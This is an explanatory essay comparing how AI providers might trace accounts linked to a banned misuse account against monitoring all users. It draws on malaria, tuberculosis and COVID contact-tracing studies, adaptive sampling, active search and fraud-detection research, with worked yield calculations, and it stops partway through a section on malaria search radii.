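# Tracing linked accounts after a detected AI misuse incident, compared with monitoring everyone

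## Two ways to look for hidden cases

AI providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI ban accounts that use their models for fraud, hacking and other forbidden purposes. The people behind a banned account may still have other accounts, and abusers with no connection to them may also remain. A provider can look for further abuse by tracing, which means reviewing the accounts linked to the banned one, or by monitoring all its users. Epidemiologists face the same choice with infectious diseases, and they have compared the two approaches in surveys, routine programmes and randomised trials.

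Suppose a provider has just banned an account for running an investment scam and can review 3,000 more accounts this month. Two hundred accounts share a payment card, a device or a network address with the banned one. The reviewers could start with those, or with accounts drawn at random or flagged by an automated classifier (a program that scores conversations for signs of abuse). Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, which is too many for any team of people to trace the accounts linked to each one.

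### Reactive case detection in malaria programmes

In the medical version, someone comes to a clinic with a fever, a blood test shows malaria parasites, and the clinic reports the case. A team then visits the patient's home and tests the people who live there and in nearby houses, usually whether or not they feel ill. The World Health Organization's malaria glossary, WHO (2025), calls this reactive case detection, and calls the patient whose case prompted the search the index case. The glossary also allows "index case" to mean the person from whom others caught the infection. For tracing, the index case is the first one found, whether or not it was the source of the others. A banned account that starts a search may therefore belong to a minor helper in a scheme that someone else runs.

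Under the 1-3-7 timetable of Cambodia's malaria programme, health workers should report and classify a case on the day of diagnosis, carry out the reactive search within three days, and investigate any new focus of transmission within seven. *Evaluating malaria reactive surveillance and response strategies in northeast Cambodia* (Siv, Htike and colleagues, 2025) examined the programme in two remote provinces. Staff typically gave 20 households as the minimum to screen around a patient, mostly within one kilometre, and they used rapid diagnostic tests. Of the 1,008 cases that qualified for a search between 2020 and 2022, teams completed only 541 searches within three days.

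Sturrock, Hsiang and colleagues (2013), in *Targeting Asymptomatic Malaria Infections*, point out that most people who carry malaria parasites have no symptoms, so clinics never see them. They also note that infections tend to cluster, with more of them in households close to a known patient than in households elsewhere. Clustering means that cases occur near one another, or linked to one another, more often than they would by chance. Without it, testing a patient's neighbours would find no more infections than testing the same number of strangers.

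The clinic's part in this is passive case detection, in which patients go to the health service and nobody searches for them. In proactive case detection, teams go out to search without an index case to prompt them. WHO's definition has them search groups at high risk, such as forest workers or people returning from a malarious country, so "risk-group screening" is a plainer name for it. At an AI provider, risk-group screening might mean reviewing every new account that pays with a prepaid card. Untargeted monitoring instead covers all users, through a classifier or a random draw.

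Sturrock and colleagues note that reactive detection needs a team on call, but that people agree to a test more readily when they know the patient whose case prompted it. Proactive campaigns are large, and where malaria is rare, many people see little reason to take part. But these campaigns can reach people who live far from any clinic.

### Snowball and ring searches

A snowball search looks for hidden cases among the contacts of known ones. *Snowball Sampling Study Design for Serosurveys Early in Disease Outbreaks* proposes it for COVID-19 antibody surveys. Researchers would test the reported contacts of known cases, then the contacts of those who test positive, and repeat this until the sample is large enough. They can also trace backwards to the people who may have infected the index case.

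A ring search covers everyone within a set distance of a known case. Two aid organisations fighting cholera in northeast Nigeria chose a radius of 150 metres around the patient's house, according to *Implementation considerations in case-area targeted interventions to prevent cholera transmission*. The distance can also be social. American tuberculosis guidance, in *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program*, recommends searching in concentric circles, starting with the people at highest risk, including those with prolonged exposure to the patient.

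Some contact searches widen according to a set rule. *Diagnostic performance of a novel ESAT6-CFP10 skin test for tuberculosis infection* describes one used after a 15-year-old pupil in China fell ill with tuberculosis. Staff tested close contacts first. They would go on to more distant contacts, and then to the whole school, if a round turned up a new case or if strong skin-test reactions were clearly more common among close contacts than among people of the same age in the area. The comparison with the local rate is worth borrowing because it widens the search where linked people are worse affected than others. It is also relevant to a difficulty that *Tuberculosis contact investigation following the stone-in-the-pond principle in the Netherlands* (van de Berg, Erkens and Mulder, 2021) describes, which is that tracers should find every infected contact without needlessly testing uninfected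 people.

Both searches can be applied to accounts. In a snowball search, reviewers would trace a payment card from the index account to another account, and continue from there only if they found abuse. In a ring search, they would review every account that shares at least one trait with the index account, regardless of what they found in the first few.

### What an AI provider can see

An AI provider holds a lot of data about each account. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment information, device and browser details, IP addresses (the network addresses from which users connect), times of use, users' prompts and the model's outputs. The version in force since July 2026 adds biometric identity checks for consumer accounts, as the news site PPC Land reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude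 accounts*.

Individual users are harder for a provider to monitor when its customer is a business. A company that builds a product on a model connects through an API (a programming interface) and identifies itself with a secret key. Requests from thousands of the company's own users may arrive under that one key. The provider knows which organisation the key belongs to, but it can reliably tell the users apart only if the organisation labels them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends but does not require such a label, the "safety identifier", which does not carry over from one OpenAI API to another. If the label is missing, one person's suspicious activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

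The conversations may have been deleted by the time a search begins. Anthropic deletes most API prompts and outputs within 30 days, as its *How long do you store my organization's data* explains, but keeps flagged material for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. Since June 2026, those agreements no longer cover its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for those models, explaining that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

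These rules set a deadline for tracing. A reviewer who reaches a linked account too late may be able to confirm the shared payment card but not whether the user did anything wrong. Even a prompt reviewer cannot see activity on other companies' services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform.

### What counts as a link

A link is a shared trait that reviewers take as a sign that two accounts have the same operator. It can be a payment card, a device, an IP address or a way of working, such as pasting the same unusual instructions into every conversation. Some links are much stronger than others. Two accounts that use the same payment card are probably related, whereas a whole university may share one IP address.

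Reviewers can make a false link, joining accounts that have no common operator or purpose. They can also miss a link between accounts that do have a common operator, as when a banned user comes back with a new email address and payment card. Proxy services, which pass many customers' requests to a model through accounts they control, make both errors more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also mentions thieves whose use of stolen API keys appeared under the owners' names.

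In malaria work, health workers test people who live next door to a known case and use the blood test to determine who is infected. Providers likewise need to use links to choose which accounts to review, and use the review to determine which ones are abusive. A provider that bans all linked accounts without reviewing them cannot know how many were abusive, so it cannot tell how well its tracing works.

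### Yield, coverage and number needed to screen

Yield is the share of people or accounts checked that turn out to be cases. The number needed to screen is how many a team must check to find one case, which is one divided by the yield. *What is the value of reactive case detection in malaria control* reports that teams in Chennai, India, screened 868 contacts of 18 malaria patients and found four infections. That is a yield of about 0.5% and a number needed to screen of 217.

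Coverage is the share of all existing cases that a method finds. (Health agencies often use the word differently. For WHO it is the share of a population that receives an intervention.)

One method can have a higher yield but lower coverage than another. Suppose the provider, which can review 3,000 accounts a month, has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Reviewing the 200 linked accounts finds 40 abusers, a yield of 20%, or five reviews per abuser. Reviewing 3,000 accounts flagged by the classifier would find 150, a yield of 5%, or 20 reviews per abuser. A random sample of 3,000 accounts would include about three abusers. Tracing is four times as productive per review as the classifier, but it finds only 4% of all abusers, compared with 15%, because there are only 200 linked accounts to review.

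With these invented figures, the best plan is to use both methods. Reviewers check the 200 linked accounts first, then spend the remaining 2,800 reviews on other flagged accounts. If the yields hold, they find 40 abusers among the linked accounts and 140 among the others, more than either method would find alone.

A classifier's yield also depends on whether it is measured per account scanned or per review. The program scanned a million accounts to produce its 3,000 flags, so its yield per account scanned is 0.015%. When reviewers' time is the scarce resource, the 5% yield per review is the figure to compare with tracing's yield.

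Sri Lanka's malaria programme shows the same gap between yield and coverage in real data. The country eliminated malaria in 2012 and has gone on searching for infections that arrive from abroad. Gunasekera, Premaratne and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative analysis of the outcome of malaria case surveillance strategies*, compared its methods over 2017–2019. Reactive detection found four cases in 35,842 blood smears, and proactive detection found three in 1,099,378. Per smear, reactive detection was about 40 times as productive. But the country recorded 158 cases in those years, and 151 of them came to light because a sick person sought care. For 2019 the records also separate the groups within each method:

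| Group tested in 2019 | Blood smears | Cases found | Smears per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who sought care | 352,313 | 47 | about 7,500 |
| Fellow travellers of an index case | 372 | 3 | 124 |
| Neighbours of an index case | 21,876 | 0 | none found |
| Other travellers from malarious countries | 6,688 | 3 | about 2,230 |
| Residents of areas at risk of renewed malaria | 343,900 | 0 | none found |

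Fellow travellers had by far the highest yield and accounted for three of the year's 53 cases. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the difference between fellow travellers and neighbours is too large to be explained by chance. Fellow travellers had been exposed to the same risk as the patient on the journey, while neighbours were screened only to catch local spread, which hardly ever occurred. For an AI provider, too, the choice of which links to follow may matter as much as the choice between tracing and monitoring.

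Tracing sometimes finds most cases. *Efficiency evaluation on case finding strategy for COVID-19 outbreak control* reports that, in outbreaks under China's "dynamic zero-case" policy, tracing close contacts found 442 of 710 cases (62%) and screening residents in low-risk areas found 108. Those infections were presumably spreading between people the tracers could reach, whereas most of Sri Lanka's patients had caught malaria separately and abroad.

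Figures like these include only the cases that somebody found. Measuring true coverage requires a separate, more thorough count. *Options for Active Case Detection of Visceral Leishmaniasis in Endemic Districts* describes a study of kala-azar, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies, in which field staff screened every household in the target villages. This gave a standard for judging cheaper methods, such as searching within 50 metres of known patients. A provider has no such census of its abusers, so it can only estimate coverage, although it can measure yield directly.

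### Where the index case comes from

Tracing can start only after a first case has been found some other way. Malaria teams can rely on sick people to come to clinics, but abusers do not report themselves, so a provider depends on classifiers, random reviews or tips. In one investigation Anthropic describes, a classifier blocked a single request, which led investigators to a much wider network. The inquiry in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp.

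Tracing therefore never finds an abuser who works alone, and it finds a group only after something else has exposed one of its members. It also shares the blind spots of whatever method found the index case. If a classifier is good at recognising phishing emails but poor at recognising investment scams, tracing from its flags will mostly uncover phishing groups. Sturrock and colleagues see the same weakness in malaria, where reactive detection may miss populations with little access to health care.

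A provider that cut its monitoring to do more tracing would soon have fewer index cases to trace from. It therefore has to decide how many linked accounts to review around each index case, and when to go back to everyone else. In the invented example, the yield from linked accounts stayed at 20% until none were left, but real yields probably fall as reviewers move from strong links to weak ones. It makes sense to stop roughly when the next linked account is no more likely to be abusive than the next flagged one. It also makes sense to reserve some reviews for random checks, which can find groups that neither the links nor the classifier would reach.

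## When following links should beat a random search

Whether tracing is worth the reviews depends on how many of the links are real and how often accounts with real links are abusive.

### The yield among linked accounts

Let q be the share of links that are true. Let p1 be the share of truly linked accounts that are abusive, and p0 the share of all accounts that are abusive. A false link leads to an account much like any other, so reviewers find abuse there at the rate p0. The yield of tracing is then:

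yield = q·p1 + (1 − q)·p0

Suppose 30% of links are true, 60% of truly linked accounts are abusive, and 0.1% of all accounts are abusive. The yield is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 18%, nearly all of it from the true links.

Subtracting a random search's yield, p0, from the formula gives the advantage of tracing, q × (p1 − p0). This advantage shrinks to zero as q approaches 0, because almost every link is then false, or as p1 approaches p0, because even real links then have nothing to do with abuse. Sri Lanka's malaria teams had the second problem when they tested the neighbours of patients who had caught malaria abroad. Likewise, one employee who misuses a company's account does not make the company's other accounts suspicious.

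The formula gives falsely linked accounts the average probability of being abusive, but the true probability may be higher or lower. Customers of the same anonymising network service could include a larger share of abusers than the general population, even if they don't know one another. Accounts falsely linked through a university network are probably less likely than average to be abusive.

### A worked example

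A hypothetical provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Of the abusive accounts, 600 form 60 clusters of ten and the other 400 are isolated. Monitoring flags 5% of the abusive accounts at random, so it finds 50, of which about 30 are in clusters and about 20 are isolated.

The chance that monitoring misses all ten accounts in a cluster is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Monitoring therefore flags at least one account in about 40% of the clusters, or 24 of them. These clusters contain about 241 abusive accounts. Monitoring has already flagged 30, which leaves 211 to find. If tracing catches 70% of those, it finds 148.

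Each flagged account also has 20 false links, so reviewers check another 1,000 accounts and find almost no abusers among them. In total, they review about 1,150 accounts, finding an abuser in about 13% of them. They would have to review roughly 150,000 accounts at random to find as many abusers.

About 800 abusers remain undetected. About 380 of them are isolated accounts that monitoring did not flag and tracing could not have reached. Another 359 are in clusters where monitoring flagged no one. Only 63 are accounts that tracing should have found but missed. Better tracing could therefore find very few more abusers, while better monitoring could expose more clusters and more isolated accounts.

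Changing the assumptions changes the yield a great deal:

| Assumption | Accounts reviewed | Abusers found through true links | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clusters of ten, 20 false links per flagged account | 1,148 | 148 | 13% |
| The same clusters, 200 false links per flagged account | 10,148 | 148 | 1.5% |
| No clusters, 20 false links per flagged account | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 300 clusters of two, 20 false links per flagged account | 1,020 | 20 | 2% |
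| Six clusters of 100, 20 false links per flagged account | 1,397 | 397 | 28% |

The yields include abusers found by chance, about one per thousand false links. With no clusters, tracing finds only these, so it is just a laborious way of drawing a random sample. With 200 false links per flagged account, tracing finds the same 148 abusers with nearly nine times the work, but its yield is still 15 times that of random review. *Limitations of malaria reactive case detection* (Parker, Landier and colleagues, 2016) found a sharper limit in simulations of villages on the Myanmar–Thailand border. Searching around patients' houses was no better than searching random houses once the radius reached about 200 metres, by which point the circle covered most of the village.

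The size of the clusters matters as much as the number of false links. In the last two rows, as in the first, 600 abusers belong to clusters, but flagging one account in a cluster of two can expose only one more.

The example also assumes that the flags fall at random, which raises tracing's yield. A real classifier is likely to flag similar accounts, and accounts in the same cluster are often similar. If the 30 clustered flags all fell in five clusters, six in each, only 20 unflagged abusers would remain in those clusters. Tracing would find 14 of them, and its yield would drop to about 1.4%.

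### Adaptive cluster sampling

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in surveys of rare animals. A team that visits random squares on a map finds nothing in most of them, but where it does find a rare bird, there are often more nearby. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) proposes a survey design that uses this clustering. The team starts with a random sample of squares. Whenever a square meets a set condition, such as containing at least one bird, the team adds the adjacent squares, and it repeats this until none of the newly added squares meets the condition. In Thompson's illustration, an initial random sample of 10 squares out of 400 grows to 45.

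This looks like a snowball search, but Thompson wanted to estimate how many animals there were. In his terms, the adaptive design is more efficient if its estimate varies less from one sample to the next than the estimate from a simple random sample of equal expected size. For one of his estimators, which replaces each first-sample square by the average of its patch, that happens when:

(1/n1 − 1/n) × σ² < W

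Here n1 is the number of squares in the first sample, n is the number in the comparison random sample, and σ² is the variance of the counts across the whole map. The left side is the precision that the random sample gains from having more than n1 squares. W is the part of the first sample's error that comes from differences between squares in the same patch. Averaging over the patch removes that error, so the adaptive design is more precise when counts differ enough within patches.

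Thompson tried this on a map where only nine of the 400 squares held any animals, in two tight groups with counts from 1 to 86. The adaptive design was between 2.8 and 13.9 times as efficient as random sampling, depending on the estimator and the size of the first sample.

The result was less favourable when he recorded only whether each square was occupied. All the squares in a patch then have the same value, so W is zero and this estimator cannot beat random sampling. With a first sample of ten squares, its variance was 87% higher than that of random sampling. A different estimator, which allows for the greater chance of hitting a large patch, matched random sampling at a first sample of about 50 squares and did much better with larger first samples.

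An account is either abusive or not, so the yes-or-no map is the closer match. Following links can still be useful there for finding cases, which is a different job from estimating their number. On that map, 21 squares are occupied, in patches of 11, six and four. A team that starts from ten random squares and follows links will examine about 18 on average. A calculation from the map gives about four occupied squares among those 18, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size.

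The same calculation shows why nobody should use a traced sample to estimate how common abuse is. About 22% of the squares the team examines are occupied, compared with 5% of all squares on the map. Thompson's estimators correct for this bias, but they work only because the first sample is random. A provider's flagged accounts are not a random sample, so the provider cannot apply the same correction.

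Thompson also observes that examining a neighbouring unit often takes less effort than starting somewhere new. The same may be true of accounts, since a reviewer who has just worked out how a scam operates can probably recognise the next account in it quickly. Quicker reviews would favour tracing even where its yield is no higher.

### Active search

Active search is a machine-learning method for finding as many targets as possible with a fixed number of checks, which is the task a provider has. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) names fraud detection as one use. The program starts with a probability that each item is a target. It chooses an item, uses one of its checks to learn whether that item is a target, and updates the probabilities of related items before choosing again.

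When only one check remains, the best choice is the item most likely to be a target. With more checks left, it can be better to choose a less likely item that is linked to others. Garnett and colleagues show this with three items, two of which are linked so that either both are targets or neither is. Suppose a reviewer has time to check two of three accounts. Two of them share a payment card and have a 10% chance of both being abusive, while the third is unrelated and has a 15% chance.

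Starting with the unrelated account and then opening one of the pair finds 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 abusers on average. Starting with one of the pair finds 2 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.335, because the result shows whether the other is abusive too. The reviewer then opens the other if the first was abusive, or the unrelated account if it was innocent. The first check in a cluster therefore gives useful information about the other accounts, which a ranking by probability alone leaves out. Garnett and colleagues also prove that a policy that looks further ahead can outperform a shorter-sighted one by any factor, though they built the cases in the proof to make the difference large.

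On real data, the benefit of looking ahead was modest. Garnett and colleagues hid the venues of 38,079 computer science papers linked by citations and had a program look for the 2,198 from the NIPS conference. It began with one known NIPS paper, much as a tracer begins with one index case. After 500 checks, a program that always chose the paper most likely to be from NIPS had found 167 on average, and one that planned three checks ahead had found 187. Random checking would have found 29. Most of the gain over random checking came from using each result to revise the probabilities of related papers, which both programs did.

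This suggests that a provider's reviewers should use early results to decide how far to follow a link. If the first few accounts on a shared device are innocent, the rest become less likely to be abusive, and reviewers should move on to other accounts.

Contact tracers face an extra restriction because they often learn who a person's contacts are only after reaching that person. In *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing*, Choo, Pan and colleagues (2025) study a search that starts at one point in each separate group and can then move only to neighbours of people already tested. Their method scores each available person by both the chance of infection and the value of the contacts who would become available to test next. They prove that this is the best possible policy when the network has no loops. *Optimizing the order of actions in contact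 tracing* (Meister and Kleinberg, 2021) uses the same branch of mathematics to derive optimal priority rules for overworked tracers.

In simulated HIV testing on real sexual networks, Choo and colleagues' method found nearly all infections after testing half the people, while other methods found about 80%. No provider could review half its accounts, so the gain may differ in a misuse investigation. The simulation also supplied the network and the probabilities, whereas a provider has to estimate how strongly each kind of link suggests misuse.

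Counting every find equally can also misdirect a search. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) gives less credit for another find of a familiar type than for one of a rare type. A provider may likewise value the fortieth account in a scam it already understands less than the first account in one it has never seen. Reviewers following that rule would leave a cluster sooner.

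### Tracing back to the source

Contact tracers usually look forward, for people the patient may have infected. They can also look backward, for the person or event that infected the patient. Looking backward is worthwhile when a few cases cause most of the others.

Suppose ten people have passed on an infection. One infected nine people and the rest infected one each, for a total of 18 and an average of 1.8. If we pick one of those 18 at random and trace who infected them, half the time we will reach the person who infected nine. Infectors found this way infected five people on average, nearly three times the average for all ten.

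*Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission* (Endo, Leclerc and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula. If each case infects R others on average, a source found by backward tracing has infected R × (1 + v²) on average, where v is the standard deviation of the number infected divided by its mean. When everyone infects the same number, v is zero and the source has infected no more people than anyone else. With one plausible set of values for COVID-19, the average case infects 1.2 people, but a source found by backward tracing has infected 8.2 on average. The chance that the source infected at least five people is 53%, compared with 6% for a random case. In the paper's simulations, adding backward tracing to forward tracing typically prevented two to three times as many later cases as forward tracing alone.

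The same arithmetic applies to people who run multiple accounts, even though accounts do not infect one another. An operator with 100 accounts has ten times as many chances of being flagged as an operator with ten. A random flag therefore tends to lead to a large operation, and even a few traces may reach a good share of clustered abuse. A provider tracing backward would go from a banned account to whoever created or sold it, and then forward to that source's other accounts.

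Contact tracers often can't tell who infected whom. In *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks*, Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2020) suggest looking first at the people who appear most often in the contact lists of known cases. A provider could do the same with a device or payment card linked to several banned accounts. Kojaku and colleagues show that backward tracing favours people with many contacts even more strongly than picking a random person's friend does. They concluded from simulations that backward tracing was "profoundly more effective" than forward tracing.

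Juul and Strogatz (2022), in *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, accept the statistical argument but reject that conclusion. Kojaku and colleagues had simulated a whole epidemic first and then removed everyone downstream of an isolated person, even though some of those people would have caught the disease from somebody else. When Juul and Strogatz simulated the epidemic and the tracing together, each isolation prevented about two infections instead of about 20. Their own estimate rose to 24 when they simulated one after the other, so the order explains the gap. Backward tracing worked better than forward tracing for a disease that is equally infectious throughout, but worse for a disease like COVID-19, in which infectiousness peaks around the first symptoms.

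Finding abusers doesn't necessarily prevent abuse. Backward tracing may well lead a provider to a person who sells accounts, but that person's customers can buy from another seller, just as people downstream in an epidemic can catch the disease from another neighbour. Counting all the customers' later abuse as prevented would therefore overstate the benefit of tracing.

Other models favour tracing in both directions. *Contact Tracing & Super-Spreaders in the Branching-Process Model* (2020) finds that neither direction alone is adequate for events where one person infects many. In *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, tracing in both directions reduced spread about twice as much as forward tracing alone.

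Field results are mixed. In *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19* (2022), Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues asked infected students in the Belgian city of Leuven about contacts up to seven days before symptoms or diagnosis, instead of the standard two. The longer window raised the number of cases found by 42%. Of the 788 extra contacts, 14.6% were infected, close to the 17.2% among standard contacts. But tracers found the extra cases on average 1.8 days later in their infection, when they had less time left to infect others.

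*The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice* (Boelsums, van de Luitgaarden and colleagues, 2023) reports a less successful effort in Rotterdam. Of 7,448 index cases, only 62 named possible sources whom a special team could pursue. The team approached 133 people and found no new cases, and the work took about one extra working day per index case.

The setting probably explains much of the difference. Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, point out that the Rotterdam trial took place in a near-total lockdown, while a variant was circulating that spread more evenly than the original virus. The trial team also did not test possible sources who had no symptoms. The health service already had more than half of the named sources on record as cases, so tracing could add little. A provider would be in the same position if its classifier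 flagged most of a cluster without tracing. If monitoring in the worked example had flagged half of all abusive accounts instead of 5%, tracing would have found about 210 more, but at 20 false links per flag its yield would have been only 2%.

### The fair comparison is the next account in the queue

The Leuven researchers compared traced contacts with students who came for a test because they had symptoms, 6.5% of whom were infected. That is a much harder standard to beat than the infection rate among random students, and it is closer to the choice a provider faces.

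A provider with a classifier has no reason to spend most of its reviews on random accounts. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system in which about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent and investigators, who could check 100 alerts a day, checked the riskiest ones. Checking 100 random transactions a day would have found one fraud every five days. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that random inspection finds fraud only in proportion to the number of checks, so finding 10% of fraud means inspecting about 10% of transactions. Random review is still useful for estimating p0, but it is a weak baseline for judging tracing because, by the formula, tracing beats it whenever q is above zero and p1 is above p0.

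The fair rival is the account with the next-highest score in the classifier's queue. Call the chance that it is abusive c. Tracing has the higher yield only if:

q > (c − p0) / (p1 − p0)

When the alternative is random review, c equals p0, so the threshold is zero. If the next account in the queue has a 5% chance of being abusive and every truly linked account is abusive, at least 4.9% of links must be true for following links to do at least as well. If only half of truly linked accounts are abusive, the threshold doubles to 9.8%.

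In the worked example, the break-even point can also be given as the number of false links per flagged account that tracing can tolerate:

| Chance that the rival account is abusive | False links per flagged account at break-even |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (random review) | no limit |
| 1% | about 320 |
| 2% | about 150 |
| 5% | about 57 |
| 10% | about 27 |
| 20% | about 12 |

With 20 false links per flagged account, tracing finds more abusers per review than a queue in which 10% of accounts are abusive, but fewer than one in which 20% are. With 200 false links, it finds 15 times as many as random review but fewer than a queue in which only 2% are abusive. A provider that compared tracing only with random review would keep the 200-link version and find fewer abusers than it would by working through that queue.

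The value of c should be the yield at the point in the queue where reviewers would stop, which is lower than the average for the whole queue. Suppose 3,000 flagged accounts yield 5% overall, but the first thousand yield 10%, the second 3% and the last 2%. Moving reviews from the bottom of that queue to tracing gives up a yield of only 2%, so tracing can produce up to about 150 false links per flagged account and still be worthwhile. Using the average would set that limit at 57 and understate the value of tracing.

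The yield from tracing also falls as reviewers move from stronger links to weaker ones. If 100 of the 1,148 linked accounts in the example shared a payment card with a flagged account, and 80 of those were abusive, the remaining 1,048 would contain 68 abusers, a yield of 6.5%. If the queue yields 10%, reviewers should check the 100 and then go back to the queue, even though the average yield across all the linked accounts is 13%.

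Reviewers following the classifier's scores would have reached some of the linked accounts anyway. If they would have reached 50 of the 148 abusers within the month, tracing added 98, and its yield on the accounts reached only by tracing is about 9%. A comparison that credits tracing with all 148 counts those 50 twice.

Investigators can also consider factors other than yield when ordering a queue. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta ranks posts awaiting human review by a value based on their likely audience size, the likely severity of the violation and the time the review will take. By similar reasoning, a link to an account that helped somebody build malware could justify a review even when the yield would be too low to justify following a link to a spammer.

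The classifier can also use the links itself. He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, did this at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company. They started with a weak warning sign of promotion abuse, grouped accounts by the merchants who received their payments, and looked for merchants where the sign was far too common to be chance. If 1% of all accounts show the sign, a merchant with 100 customers should have about one who shows it, and 30 would be about 29 standard deviations above expectation. In a test on past data, grouping raised precision (the share of flagged accounts that were fraudulent) from 16% to above 91%, and the method caught more than 99% of known fraudsters.

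This method needs no index case, so it can expose a cluster in which monitoring has confirmed no abusers. But it does need a point where the accounts converge. He and Loh argue that fraudsters have to reuse a few merchants because each new one must pass an identity check, and they expect the method to weaken where cashing out is easier. The method also needs a warning sign that most of the abusers share. In a second case, involving stolen credit cards, only 56% of known fraudsters showed the sign, and the method missed the others.

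An AI provider does not see where its abusers collect their money, but it could group accounts that share a payment card, device or distinctive instructions. An account would then move up the ordinary review queue when enough of the accounts linked to it looked suspicious. A separate tracing effort would have to find abusers whom this queue still ranked too low, which is harder than beating a classifier that scores each account alone.

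## Malaria surveys and simulations

Malaria researchers have often compared infection rates in known patients' households with rates in other households. They have also estimated what share of all infections they could find by searching around known patients. Most of the surveys support tracing, but most estimates of that share are low.

### How much more common infection is near a patient

*Quantifying Plasmodium falciparum infections clustering within households to inform household-based intervention strategies* (Stresman, Whittaker and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 studies from 20 countries. All of them used molecular tests, which detect infections too light for a rapid test or a microscope. In studies that started from a clinic patient, the odds of infection among the patient's housemates were 4.08 times the odds in randomly chosen households in the same community (95% confidence interval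 2.55 to 6.53) and 2.96 times the odds in neighbouring households (2.06 to 4.24).

Odds are the number of infected people divided by the number of uninfected people. When infection is rare, an odds ratio of 4 means roughly four times the risk. If 1% of a community is infected, about 4% of patients' housemates will be, so a team needs about 25 tests to find each infection among housemates, compared with 100 in the whole community. If 20% of the community is infected, the same odds ratio means that about 50% of housemates are infected, which is two and a half times the risk.

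Stresman and colleagues also found that the odds ratio rises as malaria becomes rarer. The trend was clear in the 11 studies that used neighbours for comparison and borderline in the six that used random households. It also appeared in national surveys of young children in 23 African countries, where children who lived with another infected child had 20.42 times the odds of infection (credible interval 19.36 to 21.53, which the paper's abstract misprints as 0.35 to 20.45). *Scientific Findings of the Southern and Central Africa International Center of Excellence* describes a pilot project in southern Zambia that fits the pattern. Molecular tests found infections in 8% of people in patients' households and 0.7% of people in random households nearby.

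This is encouraging for an AI provider because abusive accounts are a small minority. But malaria clusters in houses because residents are exposed to the same mosquitoes, whereas accounts that share a network address may have no common cause of abuse.

The contrast was smaller in the highlands of western Kenya, where malaria was more common. Aidoo, Afrane and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive case detection of Plasmodium falciparum in western Kenya highlands*, followed 50 hospital patients home. They tested 108 housemates, 612 neighbours within 100 metres, and 510 controls living at least 500 metres away. Molecular tests found infections in 28.9% of the index households, 25.3% of the neighbours and 12.9% of the controls. (The results text gives 24 of 93 housemates, or 25.8%, which would make the rates for housemates and neighbours almost identical.) A team tracing contacts would therefore need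 about four tests to find each infection, compared with about eight among the controls.

The measured difference could be too large or too small. Aidoo and colleagues only accepted control households where nobody had symptoms or had had confirmed malaria in the past 11 months, which probably made the controls look healthier than the population. But only 6.9% of schoolchildren in the area were infected, about half the rate among the controls. The controls may have lived in places with unusually high malaria rates, in which case the gap between patients' neighbours and the whole population was wider than the measured difference.

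People linked to a patient can have several times the usual risk of infection and still rarely be infected. *What is the value of reactive case detection in malaria control* reviewed seven programmes, including two of its own in India. In six of them, between 0% and 3.4% of contacts tested positive. The seventh, in Zambia, found 45%, but it tested only patients' households, so its result can't show whether malaria was more common there than in the rest of the district. Across the four studies that allowed a comparison, people who shared a household with a patient had 5.29 times the risk of people in other households.

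In one of those programmes, in Senegal, teams tested 5,520 contacts and found 23 infections, or one per 240 tests. Thirteen of the 23 were among the 81 contacts who had recently travelled. Testing only the travellers would have found more than half of the infections with 1.5% of the tests.

*Adapting reactive case detection strategies for high-risk populations* (Bennett, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of link to malaria patients in Aceh Province, Indonesia, where most patients had been working in or near the forest. The standard search, covering housemates and neighbours within 500 metres, found one infection among 847 people (0.1%). A search of people who had worked or travelled in the forest with the patient found eight among 179 (4.5%). A second molecular test confirmed only three of the eight, which would still be a yield of 1.7%.

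Bennett and colleagues did not test forest workers who had no connection to a patient, so the higher yield may have come from the link to the patient or from working in the forest. If it came from forest work, screening forest workers as a risk group would have done as well without waiting for an index case. The same doubt applies to accounts linked through an anonymising network.

### How far to search

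Most programmes test a patient's neighbours as well as housemates, but the evidence on neighbours is inconsistent. *Reactive Case Detection Strategy for Malaria Control and Elimination* (Aidoo, Aboagye and colleagues, 2023) pooled 13 studies and estimated that neighbours had 0.35 times the odds of infection of housemates. Results from individual studies ranged from 0.03 to 4.06, so the average is a poor guide to any particular village. The pooling method also assumed that every study was measuring the same underlying ratio, and the estimate rose to 0.46 when the reviewers removed five studies.

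A wider search includes more infections simply because it covers more people. To tell whether distance from the patient helps locate infections, researchers have to compare the search with testing the same number of houses elsewhere. Parker and colleagues made that comparison in their simulations of four villages on the Myanmar–Thailand border.

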